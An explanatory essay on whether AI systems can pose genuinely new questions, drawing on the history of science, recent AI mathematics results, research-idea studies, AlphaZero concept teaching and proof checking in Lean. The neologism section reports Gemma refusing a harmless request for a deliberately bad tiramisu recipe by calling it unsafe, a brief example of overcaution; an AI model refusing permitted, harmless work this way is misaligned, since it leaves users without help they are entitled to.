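Georg Cantor's work on infinity also came from reasoning. He counted two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. By this standard there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since each whole number pairs with its double. In 1873 he asked whether the whole numbers could be paired off with the real numbers in the same way, and within weeks he proved that they could not. His later, simpler proof starts from a supposed list of all the infinite decimals between 0 and 1. We can then build a new decimal, using only 3s and 7s, whose first digit differs from that of the first number on the list, whose second digit differs from the second digit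 of the second number, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete.

Once Cantor had distinguished two sizes of infinity, he could ask whether any size lies between them. Nobody could have asked this before, and no observation prompted it. But some of the background came from the physical world. Cantor reached the subject by studying infinite sums of waves, which earlier mathematicians had developed partly to describe vibrating strings and the flow of heat.

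Paul Dirac's prediction of antimatter relied on much more evidence. In 1928 he found an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with Einstein's special relativity. In relativity, the energy E of a particle with mass m and momentum p satisfies

E² = (pc)² + (mc²)²

where c is the speed of light. Taking the square root allows a negative energy as well as a positive one. Physicists had usually thrown the negative answer away, but Dirac's equation would not let him do so consistently. He proposed that electrons already fill nearly all the negative-energy states, and that an empty state would look like a particle with positive charge.

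Dirac first suggested that this particle was the proton, the only positive particle then known. But a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and other physicists pointed out that the empty state must have the same mass as an electron. In 1931 Dirac accepted this and predicted a new particle. Carl Anderson photographed its track in 1932, apparently without looking for it. Dirac had no evidence about antimatter, but his equation summed up decades of experiments on light and atoms. He also needed the proton's measured mass to see that his first answer was wrong.

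Reasoning can also produce questions by bringing together facts that nobody has compared. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that blood is unusually thick in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Hardly anyone had connected these findings. Swanson asked whether fish oil would help people with Raynaud's, and a small trial a few years later found that it helped some patients. An AI that had read every paper could ask many questions of this kind without running an experiment, but someone would still have to run trials to answer them.

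### Discoveries that began with an instrument

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity by accident in 1896, while testing whether uranium salts give off X-rays after sunlight has made them glow. Cloudy weather interrupted the experiment, so he left the salts in a drawer on a wrapped photographic plate. He developed the plate anyway and found a strong image, although the salts had had almost no sunlight. Physicists could then ask where the energy was coming from, and within a few years Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy concluded that some atoms turn into others. Before that, nobody could have asked how long half the atoms in a piece of radium take to decay.

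A superintelligence in 1890 might at least have asked whether the Sun had an unknown source of heat. Geologists thought the Earth was far older than the physicist William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) thought the Sun could be, given the sources of heat he knew of. Kelvin himself allowed in 1862 that there might be others. But working out that the source lies in the nuclei of atoms would have been much harder, because many other theories would have fitted the same facts.

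The cosmic background radiation, a faint glow left over from the early universe, is a less clear example of a discovery that came from instruments rather than reasoning. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found that their radio antenna in New Jersey picked up a steady hiss from every direction. They checked the equipment and cleaned out the pigeon droppings, but the hiss remained. Yet Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted such radiation in 1948, at a temperature of about 5 degrees above absolute zero, close to the true figure of 2.7. There had been a sign of it even earlier, in 1941, when Andrew McKellar worked out from starlight that certain molecules in space were at about 2.3 degrees, but nobody saw why that was important.

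In this case, the question and some of the evidence existed long before the discovery, but no one had connected them. A better reasoner might have done so. Radioactivity is stronger support for the view that new questions require new evidence, though it would be hard to prove that no mind could have predicted it from what people knew in 1890.

### An AI that can run experiments

A real AI could have more evidence than a webcam provides. It could read what people have already measured, and it could ask them for new measurements or control laboratory equipment itself. The question is then how much the pace of experiments would slow it down.

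Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that a lack of new evidence would hold an AI back a great deal. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds up progress. He says that no mind could find out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Experiments on living things take months or years because metabolism is slow. Simulations run faster than real processes only by leaving something out, so people still have to check them against the real processes. He writes that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

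The remark about physicists is too strong, since Dirac learned something new about particles by thinking about results other people already had. But most of Kelly's argument is about answers. He does expect AI to ask new questions, and thinks it will speed up discovery partly because it "will ask questions no human would ask".

Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose there are 100 million equally likely theories and one of them is right. Testing one theory at a time would take about 50 million experiments on average, but 27 are enough if each one splits the remaining theories in half. If we number the theories in binary, each experiment can determine one of the 27 digits of the right theory's number. The experiments can then all run at the same time, so if each takes a year, all 27 would still take only a year.

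Real experiments seldom divide theories so neatly, and this scheme works only for theories that someone has already listed. Becquerel had not listed radioactivity before he found it. When a result gives people a new concept, they can design the next experiment only after seeing that result, so ten such discoveries in a row take at least as long as ten experiments run one after another. Kelly's point about calendar time therefore applies most strongly to questions whose concepts have to come from evidence.

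*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay revised in May 2026, separates the obstacles more carefully. Some questions need a better idea, and a superintelligence would be very good at these. Others need data that nobody collected or that no longer exist. Still others need more equipment or computing than anyone can afford. The essay also includes questions about values, which a superintelligence could clarify but not settle unless people agreed on a way to settle them.

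Even complete knowledge of the laws of nature would leave some answers out of reach. The essay gives the example of a new drug, whose effect depends on the long-run behaviour of a whole body. Nobody will ever simulate a body atom by atom, so the cheapest way to find out is to run a trial and wait. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, create a different problem. If the error in predicting a billiard ball's path grows tenfold with each collision, an initial error ε becomes

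ε × 10ⁿ

after n collisions. Measuring the starting position ten times more accurately then gives only one more collision of useful prediction. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that no superintelligence could recover the information that chaos makes unpredictable, though it might find patterns in the chaos that people have missed.

These limits mostly prevent an AI from answering questions, not from asking them, since people can already ask where a billiard ball will go or whether a drug will work. The answer can come long after the question. Peter Higgs and other theorists predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists had to build the Large Hadron Collider before they found it in 2012. A faster or better theorist could have posed many more such questions in those 48 years, but would still have had to wait for the collider to find out whether this particle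 existed.

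## What AI systems have asked and answered so far

Most of the best-known discoveries by AI systems are in mathematics, and research in pure mathematics doesn't have to wait for experimental equipment such as a particle collider. Nearly all of these discoveries answer questions that people had already asked, often decades earlier. There is much less evidence on whether AI can ask good questions itself, and a large part of it concerns research ideas in computer science.

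### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the solutions were already in the existing literature. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues the problems online, marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

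Within a year AI systems really were solving some of these problems, but nobody outside the companies could tell how often the systems failed. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore set up a test with a fixed list, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, so that software can check it. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

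Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Its 172 attempts at the other problems all failed.

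One of the five was the first problem in Bloom's catalogue. Take n different positive whole numbers, none larger than N, such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. There are 2ⁿ possible selections, including the empty one, and their sums all lie between 0 and nN, so

2ⁿ ≤ nN + 1

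This means N must be at least roughly 2ⁿ ÷ n. Erdős conjectured that N must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large n is. Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts. Those two cost $405 and $1,384, both above the official limit.

A child who can add could follow this question, and Erdős had supplied it. Someone had likewise thought each of the 68 problems worth asking, and Bloom then picked it out of hundreds. Solving one is no evidence that a system would have picked the problem, let alone thought of it.

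The test also somewhat understates AI's ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 originally unsolved problems as solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions from anyone by any method, so it is not a score for any one model, but many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

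### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that they form 372 families of related results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), these came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had put to the model, which is a success rate of

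372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9%

OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, so nobody can tell what kind of problem defeats it.

As far as these accounts show, the model chose none of the 372 problems itself, and its instructions left it little room to do so. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line telling the model that even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". The model may still have asked some smaller questions. A family can include consequences of its main result, and some of these may answer questions that nobody had thought to ask. OpenAI has published no count of them.

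The results themselves are remarkable if they hold up. One concerns the multiplication of square grids of numbers, which computers do constantly. The school method needs about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n grids, and since 1969 mathematicians have been lowering the exponent. The previous record was about 2.37, and the new manuscript claims 2.25. For grids a million numbers wide, this would cut the work by a factor of

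(10⁶)^(2.37 − 2.25) = 10^0.72 ≈ 5

This ignores fixed costs, which make the method useless in practice for now.

Another manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is about where a function called zeta equals zero. Each input s to the function is a complex number, and Re(s) is its real part. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that for some fixed number θ below 1,

ζ(s) ≠ 0 whenever Re(s) > θ

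The Riemann hypothesis is the case θ = ½. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that got thinner further up the plane of complex numbers, so they had no fixed θ. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, with "no questions asked".

People contributed more to this proof than to most of the others. Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* says the proof draws on techniques that the university's Alexander Dunn and other mathematicians had developed. This was also one of the few results for which OpenAI departed from its standard procedure. OpenAI said nearly every other paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew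 Sutherland, who says people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

Independent checking has gone slowly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes these corrections to OpenAI's own audit and cites a company representative as saying that about half the results appeared without full verification. Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code that others could run.

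The quasi-Riemann proof has had the closest attention. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (19 October 2026) reports that human experts have unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. A careful reader of the manuscripts would therefore start by counting this proof and the 127 problems with Lean code as settled, and treat the rest as promising claims.

### Bigger problems, also set by people

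Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three further results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. The first was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The second was a 1,147-page proof on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, which the company kept private while five physicists examined it. The third was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999.

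That hypothesis is about puzzles in which someone has to make a long list of conditions true at once. Each condition mentions three yes-or-no variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Cleverer methods are faster, but the hypothesis states that even the best must take at least about

2^(δn)

steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed δ greater than 0. OpenAI says its model found a method that beats every such bound. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, are studying the proof, but have stressed that their involvement does not certify it.

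Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. There is now less reason to worry that the code states something other than the real hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the two Lean organisations as certifying both the statement and the proof, and IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* describes a separate examination by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still lists the problem as unsolved.

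If even half of these results prove correct, AI can answer questions that people have stated and failed to answer, including some of the hardest in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. In both subjects a computer can often check an answer, which makes it easier to train a system to find one, but nobody has an equally good way to check whether a question was worth asking.

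### Research ideas from language models

In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto used expert reviews to compare research proposals written by people and by AI. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, to write a proposal on one of seven topics. A system built on a language model wrote proposals on the same topics. They put all the proposals into the same style so that reviewers could not recognise the AI by its prose, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing who had written each proposal.

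On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, though this difference could have been due to chance.

The system was much worse at producing many different ideas. It generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the experimenters removed near-duplicates. Generating more did not help much, because the model increasingly repeated itself. Deutsch's remark that exact copies of him would compete for the same work applies rather well here.

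Reviewers also disagreed a good deal about which ideas were best, and an idea is hard to judge before anyone has tried it. For a sequel published in 2025, Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the first study. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

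The scores for the AI's ideas fell more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The AI's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. It seems the AI was good at writing proposals that looked original, and that some of the proposals' weaknesses showed only once a person had to make the experiment work.

Even so, no one had asked these questions before, and the researchers, who were paid, found a fair number of them worth 100 hours of work. The AI needed only the field's existing concepts to ask them. The experiment used a model from 2024, which was far less capable than the ones that solved the problems above. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether better models now ask better questions.

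*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on a slightly different task. The researchers gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the study does suggest that an agent can carry out research well and still judge poorly what the results amount to. That judgement matters for choosing the next question.

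The clearest recent claim outside computer science, and the most disputed, is Anthropic's statement on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people were asking about the system long before Claude was, and some of Claude's information came from them. Settling who originated the question would require comparing what the group told Claude, and when, with what Claude proposed afterwards.

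### Wolf's complaint

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in a March 2025 essay that current AI systems, like excellent students, can answer almost any exam question but do not ask questions that nobody has thought of or dared to ask. Wolf had been such a student, and says he was disappointed to find that he was a mediocre researcher. In his view, Einstein needed more than a good student's skills to get to special relativity, because he had to assume that light moves at the same speed for every observer, which contradicted common sense at the time.

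Wolf thinks the usual tests make the problem worse, because they consist of very hard questions with definite answers. He would rather test whether a model can question what it learned in training, or make a bold proposal from a small hint. He warned that companies would build "yes-men on servers" if their models lacked these abilities.

The 2026 results count against part of this. A system that only repeated what experts believe would not have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which specialists had long assumed to be true, or Erdős's conjecture about points in the plane. But contradicting experts is easier when someone has already stated the claim and asked whether it is true. Wolf was mostly concerned with claims that nobody thinks to question.

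Defenders of current systems can also reply that few people have asked these systems to come up with questions. OpenAI told its model to resolve the problem it was given. The Premacks taught the chimpanzee Sarah the question mark as a gap to fill, so the fact that she didn't ask questions afterwards was weak evidence that she couldn't. Similarly, a system trained and instructed to answer questions may have abilities that its answers don't reveal. This is only a reason to withhold judgement, though, and anyone who thinks a system can ask such questions should be able to give examples of them.

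Much simpler programs have asked questions that mathematicians took seriously. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that made conjectures about networks of points and lines. It calculated many properties of a stock of example networks and looked for inequalities that held in all of them. One of its conjectures was that in any connected network

average distance ≤ independence number

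The distance between two points is the smallest number of lines on a path between them. The independence number is the size of the largest set of points with no line joining any two of them. For three points joined in a row, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

In that case a computer produced the question and a person answered it, the reverse of what happened with OpenAI's manuscripts. Graffiti had no understanding of why the question was interesting, and a person had chosen which properties it should compare. Still, the case shows that posing a good unasked question doesn't require anything like Einstein's abilities. Searching many candidates with a decent test for discarding the dull ones may be enough, and today's systems are much better equipped for that than Graffiti was. After the October release,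 the blogger thezvi wrote that nobody can yet show that AI is better at conjectures, and expected that to take more time, but probably not much.

### What answers do to the supply of questions

An AI can also change which questions people ask by answering old ones. Researchers had written hundreds of papers that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true and used it to argue that various tasks have no fast solution. If it is false, they can ask again how fast each of those tasks can be done. Kant described this process, in which each answer leads to another question, but here a machine supplied the answer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also says that the company's result on points one unit apart has already inspired further work.

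Many mathematicians, however, fear that companies using open problems to test their models could shut down lines of inquiry too early, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal gave this warning in an open letter after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* gives its title as "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics".

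Their worry makes sense if a problem is useful partly for what people invent while failing to solve it. For example, mathematicians developed a good deal of modern algebra during the centuries they spent trying to prove Fermat's last theorem. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it before the original project has matured. People might then stop sharing promising directions, and everyone would have fewer questions to build on.

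Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Whether an answer opens new questions depends mainly on the mathematics, while the harm Tao describes depends on how companies and researchers behave, which could change.

### Looking for a new concept

If specialists adopted a concept from an AI, that would be a stronger sign that the AI had asked something new. The best candidate may be a modest one from knot theory. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind published work with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, who suspected that two ways of describing a knot were related. One is algebraic and gives a whole number called the signature, σ. The other is geometric and gives a list of measurements of the space around the knot.

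The team trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It was right 78% of the time, when guessing would have given about 25%, so there had to be some connection. They then looked at which measurements affected the prediction most and found that only three of them mattered much. The three come from two numbers, λ and μ, that describe the shape of the space close to the knot. By working with these, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

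slope = Re(λ ÷ μ)

The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. The researchers found counterexamples to their first exact version of this claim, but then proved a corrected one.

Knot theorists could then ask how the slope of a knot relates to its other properties, which nobody had asked before. The network showed people where to look, but they formed the concept themselves. They defined the slope using measurements they already had, so in principle someone could have defined it without AI. Of the four kinds of question, those about the slope best fit the unasked kind.

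A 2022 study by Boyuan Chen and colleagues came closer to a machine forming a concept on its own. They gave a program videos of moving objects and had it work out how many variables it needed to predict what would happen next. Physicists describe a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, with four variables, two angles and two speeds of rotation. The program estimated 4.7. Two of its variables seemed to correspond loosely to the angles, but the researchers could not work out what the others meant.

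These variables might be new concepts. They might also be the familiar four in a scrambled form, since there are endlessly many ways to combine four numbers into four others without losing any information. Physicists have had no reason to adopt them, because they can't say what the variables are and already have a good description of a pendulum. A more convincing case would need a system that people don't yet understand, and variables that made it easier to understand. (Chess players have had more success in learning ideas from the program AlphaZero.)

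The Riemann proof is the most interesting case because Tao had said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge says that he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, and that Claude then went well beyond him. His example is a sum of length X. A known construction called a theta lift had to replace a step that works in a simpler version of the problem, and Claude suggested chaining √X of them together, which means a thousand theta lifts in a row for a sum of length one million.

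Alpöge says this would make his fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". But the theta lift was already a standard tool, and he says the whole argument descends from one Sergei Stepanov used to settle the simpler version. From this description, the proof sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics. Mathematicians have only begun to read the 17 million lines of code, so they may still find a new concept in it.

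They will also need to check the earlier literature before calling anything new. Scientific American reports that experts who read OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 found that two of the most exciting relied on ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A system trained on nearly everything written can reuse an obscure idea, and most readers will think it is original.

So far, AI systems have answered many questions that humans had asked but not answered, and have posed some new ones of uneven quality. There is no clear example of an AI supplying a concept that humans needed before they could ask a question. If the published results included a question beyond human understanding, nobody could identify it.

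### A model that knows only the past

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. This test would deal with the problem of borrowed ideas, because the model could not have read the answer anywhere. We also already know what a good answer looks like.

The cutoff year matters because by 1911 Einstein had already published his thought experiment about the closed room and asked what it implied for light. A model that had read his papers would only need to finish answering his question. That would be a major achievement, but it would be closer to solving an open problem than to asking a new question. A test of whether a model could come up with the question itself would need training texts that stop before Einstein raised it in 1907.

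Some models with historical cut-offs exist. In late 2025 Daniel Göttlich and colleagues described a family called Ranke-4B, whose earliest version was trained only on texts written before 1913. They built it to study how people of the time wrote and thought, not to do physics. It was trained on about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while large current models are trained on tens of trillions. If such a model failed to invent general relativity, the most likely explanation would be that it was too small and was trained on too little text. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1913 to train a model as capable as today's.

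A success would also be hard to interpret. Scanned books often include later introductions and notes, and even a few pages about curved space could reveal the answer. The person writing the prompts also knows the answer, and if they ask the model whether gravity might be a matter of geometry, they have already done the difficult part for it. It would be fairer to ask what is wrong with current physics.

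Researchers have run a test of this kind in a narrower field, with good results. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program only on abstracts of materials-science papers published before a chosen year. The program gave each word a list of numbers based on the words that appeared near it, so words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. The word "thermoelectric" describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. The team looked for materials whose numbers were close to that word's but that researchers had not yet studied as thermoelectrics in any paper.

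The researchers repeated this for cut-off years from 2001 onwards and checked which materials scientists went on to study. On average, the program's top 50 materials were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years. So a fairly simple program could use old papers to find promising questions of the form "is this material a good thermoelectric?" before anyone had asked them. However, the concept was already in the papers, and the researchers chose to search for the word "thermoelectric". A model that passed Hassabis's test with a cut-off before 1907 would have to come up with its own equivalent of that word.

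## Whether people could understand or check the answer

Suppose an AI invented a word and used it to ask and answer a question that no human could have asked. People might understand the answer, check it without understanding it, or just use it. For example, an engineer understands why a bridge stands up, an inspector can test whether it holds by driving loaded lorries across it, and everyone else just uses it to cross the river. People often have one of these abilities without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

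### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence on understanding comes from chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that it still came to represent many of the concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players did not have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. (They first released the study as a preprint in 2023.)

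AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z, and looks ahead through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuations it preferred with ones it rejected. They then searched for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a rejected one. (The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.) The weights therefore pick out something that increases when AlphaZero's plan is going well. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Each list of weights was a candidate concept.

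The next two filters removed most of the candidates. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another program. The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did, and it removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 candidates in 1,000 would pass both. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so these figures don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people.

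Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
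|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but they call the study only a proof of concept. A cruder calculation shows why caution is sensible. If studying had made no difference, each of the ten concepts on which scores changed would have been as likely to go up as down. The chance of at least eight going up would then have been

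(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 56 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

The players may also have learned a more general habit of looking for surprising moves, as anyone might after seeing a dozen or more surprising solutions. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong look for such moves anyway. They could test for this effect in the program because they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. They had no comparison group of grandmasters, and one would be hard to find because so few players are at this level.

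In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, following the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero made what looks like a wasted move, sending the bishop to g5 first, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreating it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

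Anyone who plays chess can follow that explanation, but it covers only one position, and Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what that position has in common with others that illustrate the same concept. The grandmaster may have picked up a knack without being able to describe it, much as children learn grammar. The players could also already ask the question in each puzzle, which was what White should do next. So the study suggests that some people can partly learn a concept that a machine had first, at least in a game whose rules they know. This is some support for the view that following an idea is easier than originating it. It isn't evidence about concepts too unfamiliar for world champions, or about what the rest of us could learn.

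### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from examples because they agree on what counts as winning. In other subjects, people may need a way to talk about what a machine has learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for it. They grant that existing words might be enough to describe any concept at length, but point out how hard conversation would be if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. If such descriptions are always possible, no machine concept would be beyond humans merely for lack of words. They also warn that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, since a coined word is at first a placeholder, as "seven" is for a toddler.

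A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. To coin a word, the researchers add a new list and adjust only those numbers until the model responds in the intended way whenever the word appears in a prompt. In one small test, they coined a word for an answer that Gemma, a Google model, would score highly. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they requested answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma's scores for them averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they requested the opposite. When they requested a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, with the explanation that it could not provide unsafe recipes. The researchers had noticed that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the new word seemed to capture some of the model's own standard.

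Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model what new words meant in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then checked its descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the words. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way to the training examples on average, and the descriptions moved it 83%.

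However, Gemma gave "lack" as a single-word synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. To these models "lack" apparently means something like "brief", which no English speaker would guess. A description can therefore pass this test without explaining anything to a person. People also chose nearly all of the concepts in the experiment, so it mostly shows that models can describe ideas we already have.

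A real machine concept might be harder to understand, because it might not fit with the concepts people already use. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes machine concepts that conflict with how people expect familiar concepts to be related, so people have to reorganise the old concepts to add the new one. Physics students have to do something similar when they learn to distinguish weight from mass.

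The obvious way to find out whether a person has learned something from a machine is to test the person. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed this in 1988. He called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine can communicate what it has learned in a form that measurably improves a human's performance. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measures the improvement with two groups of people. One group studies examples and the other studies the machine's explanations of them, and both then face new cases:

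effect = average score with explanations − average score with examples alone

In the paper, explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning (choosing which example to examine next). Stronger models may do better, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out, because people's impressions are unreliable. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people who could correct the concepts a model was using agreed with it more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and some came to trust the model too much.

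### Checking a proof nobody has followed

Mathematicians normally check a proof by following it. A proof assistant, such as Lean, lets them check one that they can't follow. Someone writes the definitions and the statement to be proved in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of the proof obeys one of a fixed set of logical rules and that the steps lead to the statement. If an AI includes a false step, the kernel rejects the proof, regardless of how the AI found it or whether the AI was honest. People need to trust only the kernel and the computer it runs on, and they need to read only the definitions and the statement, even if the proof is millions of lines long.

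Reading the statement takes some care. In Lean, by convention, dividing a number by zero gives zero. Subtracting 3 from 2 also gives zero if the numbers are natural numbers, since those don't go below zero. A formal statement can therefore resemble a famous conjecture and mean something slightly different, and perhaps much easier to prove. The kernel can't detect this because it has no access to what people meant. (Nor can it help with the OpenAI manuscripts that came without any formal code.)

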